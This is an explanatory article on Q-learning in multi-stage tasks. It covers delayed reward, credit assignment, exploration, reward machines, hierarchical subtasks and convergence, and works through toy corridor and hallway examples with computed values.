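# Q-learning, credit assignment and reward shaping in multi-stage tasks

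## What a Q-learning agent is and why delayed reward is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the correct action. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto single out trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish the field. Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, one of the field's simplest algorithms, in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). A Q-learning program stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects these estimates as it gains experience.

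Delayed reward makes learning hard. Many tasks have several stages and give a reward only when the last one is complete, so the program has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it. If every good action were rewarded immediately, the program could simply repeat the rewarded actions. Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps to help, but the program may then learn to collect those rewards and never finish the task.

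### A six-step corridor

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number.

An example task is a corridor with six states, s0 to s5, and an exit beyond s5. The agent starts in s0 and has two actions in every state. "Forward" moves it to the next state or, from s5, through the exit. "Back" undoes the last step, and does nothing at s0. Moving from s1 to s2 picks up a key, and moving from s3 to s4 opens a door. Going back from s2 to s1 puts the key down, and going back from s4 to s3 shuts the door, so the agent always holds the key in s2 and never holds it in s1. The agent receives a reward of 10 for exiting and 0 for every other move, including picking up the key and opening the door.

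An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the exit, or a time limit. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go forward" or "toss a coin". The corridor is a small *multi-stage task* because the agent must reach several subgoals, here in a fixed order, to get the final reward. It is also a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

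### Return, discounting and Q-values

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition of the *return*, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. If the rewards from that moment on are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so forth, then

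return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ = 0.9, so a reward loses a tenth of its worth with each step of delay.

A *Q-value* is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy. That policy is usually the best one available, as it is for all the Q-values below. The expected return is an average over any randomness in the environment. The corridor has none, so its Q-values are exact returns.

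The easiest way to find them is to start at the end. In s5, going forward gives an immediate reward of 10 and ends the episode, so its value is 10. In s4, going forward gives no reward but leads to s5, whose best value is 10, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Repeating this calculation gives 8.1 for s3, 7.29 for s2, 6.561 for s1 and 5.905 (rounded) for s0. The values for "back" are calculated the same way. In s3, for example, going back leads to s2, whose best value is 7.29, so the value of going back is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.561.

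| State | Situation | Q-value of "forward" | Q-value of "back" |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | at the start | 5.905 | 5.314 |
| s1 | next to the key | 6.561 | 5.314 |
| s2 | holding the key | 7.29 | 5.905 |
| s3 | at the closed door | 8.1 | 6.561 |
| s4 | through the open door | 9 | 7.29 |
| s5 | next to the exit | 10 | 8.1 |

"Forward" has the higher value in every row, so the best policy is to go forward everywhere. Going back adds two steps, the step itself and the step to return, so it multiplies the value by 0.81. At s0 it adds only one step. Without discounting (γ = 1), all twelve entries would be 10, because an agent that acts well afterwards still reaches the exit however many steps it has wasted, and the table would not favor either action.

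Sutton and Barto distinguish reward, which measures what is good immediately, from value, which measures what is good in the long run. In the table, eleven of the twelve state-action pairs have an immediate reward of 0, so an agent that looked at immediate reward alone could tell the actions apart only in s5.

### Learning values or adjusting the policy

Q-learning is a *value-based* method. It stores estimated Q-values rather than a separate policy, and derives its policy from them by taking the action with the highest value. Other methods adjust the policy directly. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Evolutionary methods try out whole policies, keep the ones that score best and vary them at random. Actor-critic methods are hybrids in which one component adjusts the policy and another learns values to guide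 it.

Sutton and Barto use noughts and crosses to compare evolutionary methods with methods that learn values. An evolutionary method holds a policy fixed, plays many games with it and counts the wins. Because it uses only the final results, the whole policy gets credit for a win, including the moves it prescribes for positions that never arose. A method that learns values can judge individual positions, using information from within each game that the evolutionary method ignores. Sutton and Barto favour value methods, but they grant that searching directly among policies can work well when good policies are common or when the agent cannot observe the full state.

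Because Q-values are attached to actions rather than states, an agent can choose an action without knowing where it leads. If an agent in s2 knew only that s3 is worth 8.1 and s1 is worth 6.561, it would still need to know which action leads to which state. With Q-values, it only has to compare the values of its two actions. The abstract of *Learning from Delayed Rewards* says that animals could likewise learn the values of actions directly, without a model of the environment and without remembering situations and actions for more than a short time.

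### The credit-assignment problem

The derivation above started from the exit and worked backward through a corridor whose layout was known in advance. An agent that learns by trial and error starts at the other end without knowing the layout, and at first moves more or less at random.

Suppose the agent chooses each action by a fair coin toss. It then needs 42 steps on average to reach the exit for the first time. On average, 21 of those moves are "forward" and 21 are "back", and the two are also equal in each state. The agent receives a single reward of 10 at the end. If it then raised its value estimate for every action it took by the same fixed amount, "back" would gain as much as "forward" on average, so the agent would learn nothing about which action to prefer, even though it had reached the exit.

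Minsky (1961) called the general difficulty the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess involves a vast number of internal decisions, and the final win or loss does not show which ones mattered. Minsky asked whether, if a million decisions went into a win, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the decisions are largely independent of one another, and that systems of that kind are weak problem solvers.

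Minsky cited a system built by R. M. Friedberg as a cautionary example. It generated random 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer and, whenever a program worked, reinforced its individual instructions. The system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took on the order of a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment, because the system credited instructions one at a time even though a program works through a group of instructions acting together.

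The temporal part of the credit assignment problem concerns actions spread over time, while the structural part concerns which component inside the learner deserves the credit, such as a weight in a neural network. Richard Sutton wrote his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), on the temporal part. The thesis explored a learner that he, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson had built to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One component adjusted the policy. The other used the failure signal to learn to evaluate control decisions from moment to moment, which provided feedback for the policy before a failure occurred. Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) then set out the general idea. Conventional methods assign credit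 by comparing a prediction with the eventual outcome, whereas temporal-difference methods compare each prediction with the next one.

Watkins found the link to the backward calculation. In *Turing Award 2025*, a page of recollections, he describes reading the pole-balancing paper on a flight home from a conference in 1987 and feeling sure that some theory must explain why the algorithm worked. He found the theory in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a family of methods that compute best policies with the kind of reasoning used for the table above. Those methods assume that the whole environment is known. Watkins asked what an animal or agent could learn if it saw only one state at a time, and one-step Q-learning was the simplest answer he considered. His thesis sketched a proof that the method converges on the right values. Peter Dayan later pointed out that the sketch did not establish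 convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof in 1992.

Q-values are a way of handling the credit-assignment problem, but how well they measure credit is disputable. The value of going forward from s0, 5.905, is a forecast of future reward. It is not that action's share of the reward of 10, since the six "forward" values add up to far more than 10. The gap between the values of the two actions in a state might be a better measure of credit. That gap is 0.59 at s0 and 1.9 at s5, which makes the last step about three times as important as the first, even though the agent needs both. Pignatelli and colleagues find wide agreement on the informal idea of credit as how much an action contributed to a later outcome, but no settled mathematical definition, and they treat the difference between an action's credit and its value as an open question. This matters less for choosing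 actions, since an agent with correct Q-values acts correctly however credit is defined.

### Rewards the agent has never received

Until the agent first goes through the exit, every reward it has seen is 0, so there is nothing to assign credit for. If its estimates also started at 0, they are all still 0, and no method of assigning credit can improve them. Reaching the first reward is a separate problem, called *exploration*.

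Sutton and Barto explain that to obtain reward, an agent should prefer actions that have worked before, but to discover such actions, it has to try ones it has not yet chosen. A common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

How well this works before the first reward can depend on how the program breaks ties. When all the estimates are 0, both actions are tied for best. If the program breaks ties at random, the agent chooses each action with equal probability and needs the 42 steps already mentioned. If the program instead breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and that action is "back", then with ε = 0.1 the agent goes forward only one time in twenty. With the same corridor, reward and learning algorithm, it now needs about 55 million steps on average to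 find the exit.

The difficulty of undirected exploration also depends on the layout of the task. In the corridor, a wrong move sets the agent back only one step. If every "back" returned it to s0, a coin-tossing agent would need 126 steps on average. With twenty stages instead of six, it would need about 2.1 million, compared with 420 in a corridor of that length where "back" undoes only one step. Undirected exploration therefore becomes impractical at fewer stages in tasks where a mistake sends the agent back to the start.

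In practice the two problems interact, because the agent's estimates affect where it explores. Watkins illustrates this in *Turing Award 2025* with a half-trained Q-learning agent on a grid of 500 by 500 squares, which follows the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. Value spreads slowly and unevenly from the target square, in long strips along the paths the agent happened to take. Within the region it has learned about, the agent keeps to habitual paths that are not the best ones. Starting with high estimates would make it explore more, but Watkins considers this workable only in a small grid, because in a larger space the agent would explore far too much. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides "half an algorithm" and that the other half is the control of exploration.

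### What the designer wants, what the reward pays for, what the agent learns

The "goal" of such an agent could mean at least three things, and these can differ from one another.

The designer wants the agent to get out of the corridor, but the agent receives only the reward as written, which is 10 for the exit and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The *task reward* is the reward that represents what the designer wants done, before anyone adds to it to help learning. The behaviour that training produces is whatever policy the agent's estimates imply when training stops.

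In the corridor, the designer's intention and the written reward agree, since going forward everywhere is what the designer wants and also earns the highest return. They would disagree if the designer also wanted the door shut afterwards but left that out of the reward. The agent would then leave the door open, which is correct under the reward it was given. The behaviour can also fall short of the written reward. An agent whose training stopped early may have good estimates for s4 and s5 but no useful ones for s0, so it may dither at the start even though the reward is correct. Longer training can fix the dithering, but it will not make the agent shut the door, because the reward doesn't include that.

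When an agent dithers at s0 for thousands of episodes, a natural remedy is to add *shaping rewards*, which here would be extra rewards for picking up the key and opening the door. An agent that chooses each move by coin toss first picks up the key after an average of 6 steps, opens the door after 20 and reaches the exit after 42. With the extra rewards, it would have something to learn from much sooner, and each reward would arrive close to the actions that earned it. Minsky himself proposed managing credit assignment by reinforcing partial goals locally. He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of artificial intelligence, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for a machine to learn from in the time available. Shaping rewards look especially safe in the corridor because the agent cannot reach the exit without picking up the key and opening the door, so a designer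 could reasonably suppose that the agent would earn them only by making progress.

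## Describing the task so that the agent can tell the stages apart

In the six-step corridor, position alone identifies the stage, because going back undoes the last step. Few tasks work this way. An agent that has picked up a key, for example, normally keeps it when it walks back, so it can be in the same place at two different stages. The designer has to make sure that the state distinguishes them.

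### A hallway that needs a memory

Q-learning relies on the *Markov property*, which means that once the current state and action are given, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. This property makes the corridor a Markov decision process. The agent looks up its Q-values by state, so it cannot act on anything the state leaves out.

An agent starts in the middle cell of a three-cell hallway, with a key in the left cell and a door in the right cell. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall does nothing. Entering the left cell picks up the key. Entering the right cell with the key opens the door, earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while entering it without the key does nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, as before. The best route is left, right, right.

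Suppose the state consists only of the agent's cell. A deterministic policy then has one action for the middle cell, and neither choice completes the task. If the action is "left", the agent fetches the key, returns to the middle and goes left again, forever. If it is "right", the agent keeps walking to the locked door and back without ever fetching the key. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability in the middle cell, and turns back immediately at either end, finishes in 7 moves on average. No other probabilities give a lower average.

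*DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the Markov property can fail in the rewards, the transitions or both. Here it fails in both, because moving from the middle cell to the right cell sometimes gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and sometimes does neither, depending on whether the agent has already visited the left cell.

Q-learning on this state learns to prefer "right" in the middle cell rather than to toss a coin, however the agent explores. Going left from the middle brings the agent back there two moves later with no reward on the way, so the value of "left" settles at 0.81 times the cell's best value, which is therefore the value of "right". If the agent explores by coin toss, the values settle around 8.4 for "right" and 6.8 for "left". An agent that follows these values without exploring never gets out. With ε = 0.1 it does get out, because one move in twenty from the middle goes left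 at random, but it takes about fourteen times as many moves as necessary.

Adding "has key" to the state solves the problem. The middle cell becomes two states. Without the key, "left" is worth 8.1 and "right" 6.561. With the key, "left" is still worth 8.1, but "right" is worth 10. The agent can now go left the first time and right the second. However, the table gets larger. Each yes-or-no fact at most doubles the number of states, so ten independent ones could multiply it by 1,024.

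### Reward machines

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general way to track the stage. A *reward machine* is a small automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The designer lists the events that matter and supplies a *labelling function*, code that detects which of them have just occurred. Each event can move the machine to a new state, and the machine also determines the reward.

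The machine for the hallway task has two states, "needs key" and "has key", and an end point. It starts in "needs key". Reaching the left cell moves it to "has key" and gives no reward. Reaching the door in "has key" gives a reward of 10 and ends the task, whereas reaching the door in "needs key" gives no reward and does not change the state. At every step, the agent moves, the labelling function detects any event, the machine updates its state and outputs the reward, and the agent chooses its next action based on the pair (cell, machine state). The reward is Markov over these pairs, so ordinary Q-learning and its convergence guarantee apply.

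So far this gives the agent the same information as the "has key" fact. The gain comes from letting the learning program read the machine's rules. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since somebody had to program it. After each real move, the program can work out what the reward and the next machine state would have been for each of the machine's states.

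Suppose all the agent's estimates are 0, and its first move in the hallway is to the right, without the key, which earns no reward. The same move with the machine in "has key" would have earned a reward of 10, so the program also updates the Q-value for going right from the middle with the key. With a learning rate of 0.5, which closes half of the gap, this value rises from 0 to 5. The agent now has a useful estimate of what to do once it holds the key, even though it has never touched the key or received a reward.

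The method requires a move to have the same physical result at every stage. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) proves that Q-learning with these extra updates converges on an optimal policy under this assumption. The assumption holds in the hallway because the agent ends up in the door cell with or without the key. If the hallway continued beyond the door, a failed attempt to pass through would not show where the agent would have ended up with the key, so the environment's own state would have to record whether the agent was carrying it.

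The 2018 experiments used an office laid out as a grid, with tasks such as delivering coffee without stepping on a decoration, or patrolling four points in order. Three of these tasks have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, so the program keeps 13 sets of Q-values and updates all of them after every move. An agent that wanders into the office while on patrol therefore gets better at delivering coffee. Over 30 trials of 50,000 steps on four tasks, this method learned to perform every task optimally, while plain Q-learning did not find an optimal policy. Plain Q-learning was also given the machine's state, so the difference came from the extra updates. Some of that advantage came from sharing experience between tasks, since updating every stage still did better, but by less, when the 2020 experiments trained agents on the coffee-and-mail task alone.

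The extra updates increase computing time. In the single-task office runs, the average rose from 2.5 to 11.9 seconds. With ten tasks in a grid world modelled on the game Minecraft, it rose from 1.3 to 49 minutes. The added time matters little if each step of experience is hard to collect, as on a physical robot, but it matters more if the environment is a fast simulator.

### Who writes the machine

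Both papers leave the designer to write the machine and the labelling function, and the later one assumes that event detectors never make mistakes. A finite machine also cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a task like "put back as many boxes as you took out" for an arbitrary number of boxes. Recent work has tried to relax each of these requirements. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory that lets the machine express some tasks that a finite machine cannot. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace the labelling function with formulas that the program evaluates directly on the agent's observations, and they report the same results as existing reward-machine methods. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses unreliable detectors.

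Language models can do some of the writing. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used GPT-4o to turn a task description and an image of the environment into a machine, the code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each stage. They tested this on three grid tasks with locked doors, keys and, in one case, an obstacle. A deep Q-network (a Q-learner that stores its estimates in a neural network) earned close to the maximum reward on all three with the generated machine and made no progress without it. *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from descriptions in plain language and links the resulting machines to visual input.

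The comparison in *ARM-FM* does not isolate the effect of stage memory, because the generated machines also give a reward for each completed stage. In a further experiment that separates the two, Creus Castanver and colleagues trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once, giving it the stage rewards, the description of the current stage, or both. With only the rewards, the agent learned something but struggled, because it had no information about which subgoal to pursue. With only the descriptions, its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. It still performed well on ten tasks only when given both.

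### Splitting the task into subtasks

An older approach gives each stage its own learning problem. In the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh published in 1999, an *option* consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. The agent chooses among options much as it would among single actions.

In the hallway, the options might be "fetch the key", which stops in the left cell, and "go to the door", which stops in the right cell. These make the task solvable even when the state is only the agent's cell. The agent chooses "fetch the key" in the middle cell and "go to the door" in the left cell, and the second option carries it back through the middle without a new decision there. The running option serves as the memory that the agent has the key. If something interrupted that option in the middle cell, the original problem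 would return, because the agent would have to choose again without knowing whether it had the key.

Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) describes MAXQ, a method that arranges subtasks in a hierarchy where one subtask can call another. For each subtask, the designer specifies when it ends, which actions or other subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward* that indicates how desirable each way of ending is. The agent uses the pseudo-reward only to learn that subtask and does not count it towards the reward for the whole task.

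Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid, which must pick up a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to one of the same four. Every action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery adds 20. The task divides into "get" and "put", both of which call "navigate". The value of calling a subtask is the reward expected while it runs plus the reward expected for finishing the parent task afterwards. If the passenger is one move away and the destination is seven moves beyond that, the reward during "get" is −2, for the move and the pick-up. The reward for finishing afterwards is 12, which is 20 minus 1 for each of the seven moves and the drop-off, so the total is 10. Storing the two parts separately lets "get" and "put" share what the agent learns about navigation. It also lets the agent ignore everything except the taxi's square and its target during "navigate", which leaves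 100 combinations instead of the full task's 500 states.

### When every subtask is optimal and the whole is not

Dividing a task this way can lower the quality of the best policy the agent can learn. Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the given hierarchy earns more total reward. He calls it *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. MAXQ aims for the weaker standard, recursive optimality, so that the agent can learn a subtask without regard to where it will be used. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may earn less reward than the best policy for the original task, since the hierarchy can rule that policy out.

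Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next, with a reward of -1 per move. The first room has two exits. The goal is 2 moves from the upper exit and 6 from the lower one. The designer defines a subtask "exit the room" that ends at either exit, and gives both endings a pseudo-reward of 0. Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one. The best policy for the subtask takes the lower exit because it is closer, and the robot reaches the goal in 8 moves. Going through the upper exit would take 6. The robot follows an optimal policy in each room but takes a third more moves than it needs to.

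Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 would correct this, because the subtask would then account for the rest of the journey. But the designer would need to know those values beforehand, and they are part of what the agent was supposed to learn. An algorithm by Dean and Lin starts from guesses and revises them, but it has to solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, and Dietterich notes that this is not always faster than solving the undivided task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another remedy, which is to pass relevant state features to the subtask as parameters. If the choice of exit were a parameter, the parent task could learn to select the upper one.

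A badly chosen ending for a subtask can trap the robot in a loop, not just lengthen its route. In Dietterich's example, the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the second room's subtask succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most of the second room, a doorway back into the first is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth between the rooms forever. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in practice.

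In 2020, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared a method that updates every stage with a hierarchical one that learns a separate option for each move between reward-machine states. In one task, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. With the hierarchical method, it completed about 6 laps. The options were rewarded only for reaching the next point, so the robot ran there at full speed and overshot before it could turn. With the method that updates every stage, the robot learned to slow down before the turn and completed 9 laps. An agent trained without either method was no better than random after 30 million training steps.

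The order was reversed on another task, in which the robot had to run past several markers to a far point and was rewarded only there. With the hierarchical method, the robot got there in under 90 steps. With updates to every stage, it got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, because no stage of the machine would have given a reward before the robot reached the end. In the six-step corridor, too, the exit is at the far end whatever the stage, so extra updates would not bring the first reward any sooner.

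### Choosing a description, and recognising a missing stage

For a task with two or three stages, adding the missing fact to the state takes the least work, and the agent can still learn the best policy. A reward machine becomes worthwhile when stages branch, when they can occur in several orders, or when many tasks share the same events. It needs a reliable labelling function, because one missed event leaves the agent acting on the wrong stage for the rest of the episode. Splitting the task into subtasks works well for long chains whose parts have little effect on one another. The designer must judge how good each way a subtask can end is for the rest of the task, and a wrong judgement is hard to notice because every part of the resulting behaviour looks competent.

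If none of these is in place, the agent typically repeats an early stage or goes to a later one before it is ready, and sometimes succeeds by accident while it is still exploring. Longer training does not help, and extra rewards may not either. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents with and without memory on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember which squares were safe. They trained the agents with a policy-gradient method, but the missing information would hamper Q-learning too. The agent without memory succeeded in 6% of attempts. When a small reward was added for each step of progress along the path, its success rate was 5%, while that of one of the agents with memory rose from 16% to 75%.

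A network with memory can learn to track the stage by itself, but not reliably. In a second task, Malegaonkar and colleagues placed an object near the start that indicated which way to turn at a distant junction. Two common memory networks, the GRU and the LSTM, chose correctly only half the time, no better than chance. With a bonus for exploring, they succeeded in 92% and 98% of attempts, while the agent without memory reached only 50% with the same bonus.

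## How Q-learning carries a final reward back through the stages

Once the state shows which stage the agent has reached, Q-learning can estimate the value of each action at each stage by applying a single rule after every move.

### The update rule

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The program then changes one entry in its table, the estimate Q(s, a):

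new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate among the actions b available in s′, or 0 if the episode has ended. The *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, b), is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as currently estimated. The *temporal-difference error* is the target minus the old estimate, and the learning rate α is the fraction of this error that one update removes. With α = 1 the target replaces the old estimate, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the target.

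In the corridor, all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5. When the agent first goes through the exit from s5, the target is 10, the error is 10 and the estimate rises to 5. The second time, the error is 5 and the estimate rises to 7.5.

For every other state, the target depends on another estimate, so the agent corrects one guess using another. This method, called *bootstrapping*, lets the agent learn from each move without waiting for the episode to end, but the agent learns nothing about the exit from a move unless the next state's estimate already reflects the exit.

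The target uses the highest estimated action value in s′, even if the agent then explores and takes a different action. This makes Q-learning *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the values of one policy while the agent follows another. Singh and colleagues say that off-policy algorithms may update on the basis of hypothetical actions, which lets them, at least in principle, separate exploration from control. An agent that tosses a coin for every move in the corridor still learns that going forward from s0 is worth 5.905, which is what it would earn if it went forward from then on. An *on-policy* method, which evaluates the agent's actual behaviour, would value the same action at 1.20, because a coin-tossing agent takes so long to get out.

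### One state per episode

Suppose the agent goes forward at every step of every episode, with α = 1. In the first episode, the first five moves earn nothing and lead to states with a value of 0, so they don't change any estimates. The sixth move sets the value of s5 to 10. In the second episode, the move from s4 leads to a state now worth 10, so s4 gets a value of 9. The effect of the reward moves back one state per episode and reaches s0 in the sixth episode, when all six "forward" estimates are correct.

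With α = 0.5 the reward travels back at the same pace, but each state receives only half of what its target offers:

| After episode | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.013 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.456 | 2.531 | 6.188 | 9.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.205 | 1.367 | 4.05 | 7.313 | 9.688 |
| 6 | 0.092 | 0.718 | 2.506 | 5.316 | 8.016 | 9.844 |
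| 12 | 3.618 | 5.289 | 6.758 | 7.944 | 8.971 | 9.998 |
| True value | 5.905 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After six episodes s5 is within 2% of its true value, while s0 has learned less than 2% of its own.

These numbers follow a general law, which is easiest to see through an imaginary card game that Watkins and Dayan devised for the convergence proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). Each card records one move the agent has made, and the cards are stacked in order with the newest on top. To play "forward" from s0, the player searches down the deck for the newest card that records that move and tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks further down for another card for the same move. On heads, the player collects the reward written on the card, goes to the state the move led to, and continues with only the cards underneath. A player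 who runs out of cards receives the initial estimate, which here is 0. Watkins and Dayan prove that the best expected return in this game is exactly the estimate that Q-learning holds at that point.

In the corridor, every episode adds one card for each state. Suppose the coin lands heads on the s0 card from episode 6. The player moves to s1, but the s1 card from episode 6 lies higher in the deck, among the cards already discarded, so the next usable one comes from episode 5. Each episode therefore allows one toss. From s0, the player needs six heads to collect the reward of 10. From a state with d further states between it and the exit, the player needs d + 1. After n episodes, then,

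fraction of the true value learned = probability of at least d + 1 heads in n tosses, where each toss lands heads with probability α.

For s0 after six episodes with α = 0.5, this is the probability of six heads in six tosses, or 1/64. Dividing 5.905 by 64 gives 0.092.

The average number of heads in n tosses is nα, which reaches d + 1 after (d + 1)/α episodes. This is roughly how long Q-learning takes to learn a good part of a state's value. For s0, it is 12 episodes with α = 0.5 and 60 with α = 0.1, by which time Q-learning has learned 61% and 56% of the value respectively. Learning more than 90% with α = 0.5 takes 17 episodes. The number of episodes grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. A longer corridor also takes more moves per episode, so the total number of moves grows with the square of the length.

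*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes a stronger claim about delayed rewards. It proves that, without discounting, the first update to reach a state i steps before the rewarded one is only α^(i+1) times the reward, and concludes that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. This conclusion is meant for agents whose path varies at random. On a fixed path, the number of updates needed does not grow exponentially, because larger updates soon follow the tiny first one. In a corridor of 20 states with α = 0.5, the first nonzero estimate at s0 is less than a millionth of the true value, but after 40 episodes the estimate reaches 56% of it.

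The agent also does not need accurate values to act well. After six episodes, the estimates in s0 are 0.092 for "forward" and 0 for "back", which is enough to choose correctly. In this corridor, "back" can never overtake "forward", even if the agent has tried going back many times. The estimates start at 0 and only rise, and the estimate for "back" never exceeds 0.9 times the one for "forward" in s0, or 0.81 times in the other states. But this depends on the corridor having no randomness. If rewards or moves varied by chance, a lead of 0.092 could easily disappear.

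### The cost of finding the reward

The calculation above assumes an agent that always goes forward, which is already perfect behaviour, so it leaves out the search for the exit. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between forward and back needs 42 moves on average, which is the sum 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12. Each step forward takes 2 more moves on average than the one before it, because after a "back" the agent has to regain lost ground. For N states the sum is N(N + 1).

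If every "back" returned the agent to s0, it would need N heads in a row, which takes 2^(N+1) − 2 tosses on average.

The first success shortens the next search. Suppose the agent follows its estimates and tosses a coin only where they are tied. After the first episode s5 has a value, so in the second episode the agent wanders only until it reaches s5 and then goes straight out. In the third it wanders only until it reaches s4. The first six episodes average 42, 31, 22, 15, 10 and 7 moves, and every later episode takes the minimum of 6. The estimates after each episode are the same as in the table, because the agent wanders only among states whose values are still 0.

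The agent takes 127 moves over those six episodes, a third of them before it receives any reward. In the version where "back" returns it to the start, the episodes take 126, 63, 32, 17, 10 and 7 moves, so the first episode accounts for about half of the total. The same holds with twenty states, where the first episode takes about 2.1 million moves and the second about half as many. Carrying the reward back faster could save much of the wandering in later episodes, but it would not shorten the first.

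### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the true Q-values of the best policy. The theorem applies when the task is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and the estimates are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity and their squares to a finite number.

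The infinite sum lets the estimates move any distance from where they started. The finite sum of squares makes the updates shrink fast enough for random variation to average out. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit to a pair meets both conditions. A constant rate fails the second, although it works in the corridor, which has no randomness.

Suppose instead that the exit gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability. The true value of going forward from s5 would still be 10, but with a constant learning rate α the estimate would keep fluctuating around it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give a formula for the variance of such a running average, which in the long run is α/(2 − α) times the variance of the individual samples. The estimate for s5 would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.8 for α = 0.5, or 2.3 for α = 0.1. With α = 1, it would equal the last reward.

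Correcting guesses with other guesses leads to the right answer because of discounting. If the estimate for the next state is wrong by some amount, the target is wrong by only γ times that amount. Pignatelli and colleagues note that the Bellman operator, which replaces every estimate with its expected target at once, is therefore a *γ-contraction*. They state this for the values of a fixed policy, but it also holds when the target contains a maximum. Each sweep over all the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so seven sweeps are enough to halve it when γ = 0.9, but it may take 69 when γ = 0.99.

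Watkins and Dayan extend the theorem to tasks without discounting if the agent will eventually reach a goal state whatever it does. The corridor does not meet this condition, because an agent that always went back would stay inside forever.

The theorem describes only the limit of infinitely many visits, not the speed of learning. In the card game, learning can be slow even with a learning rate that the theorem permits. When the rate changes from episode to episode, the coin's bias changes with it, and the average number of heads is the sum of the rates so far. The table below gives the number of episodes it takes for that sum to reach the number of heads needed from s0. By then, the learned value of s0 is at least half its full value.

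| Learning rate in episode n | Meets the theorem's conditions | Six states | Twenty states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 12 | 40 |
| 1/n^0.75 | yes | 31 | about 1,180 |
| 1/n | yes | 227 | about 272 million |

The agent goes forward at every step in these cases, so none of the delay comes from exploration. With a learning rate of 1/n, the early episodes, when the targets were still 0, count as much in the average as the later ones. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) shows that, in general, the time to converge at this rate can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. With a rate of 1/n^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, it grows only polynomially. The paper also includes a simple example proving that the exponential growth is caused by the 1/n rate and not by a weakness in the analysis.

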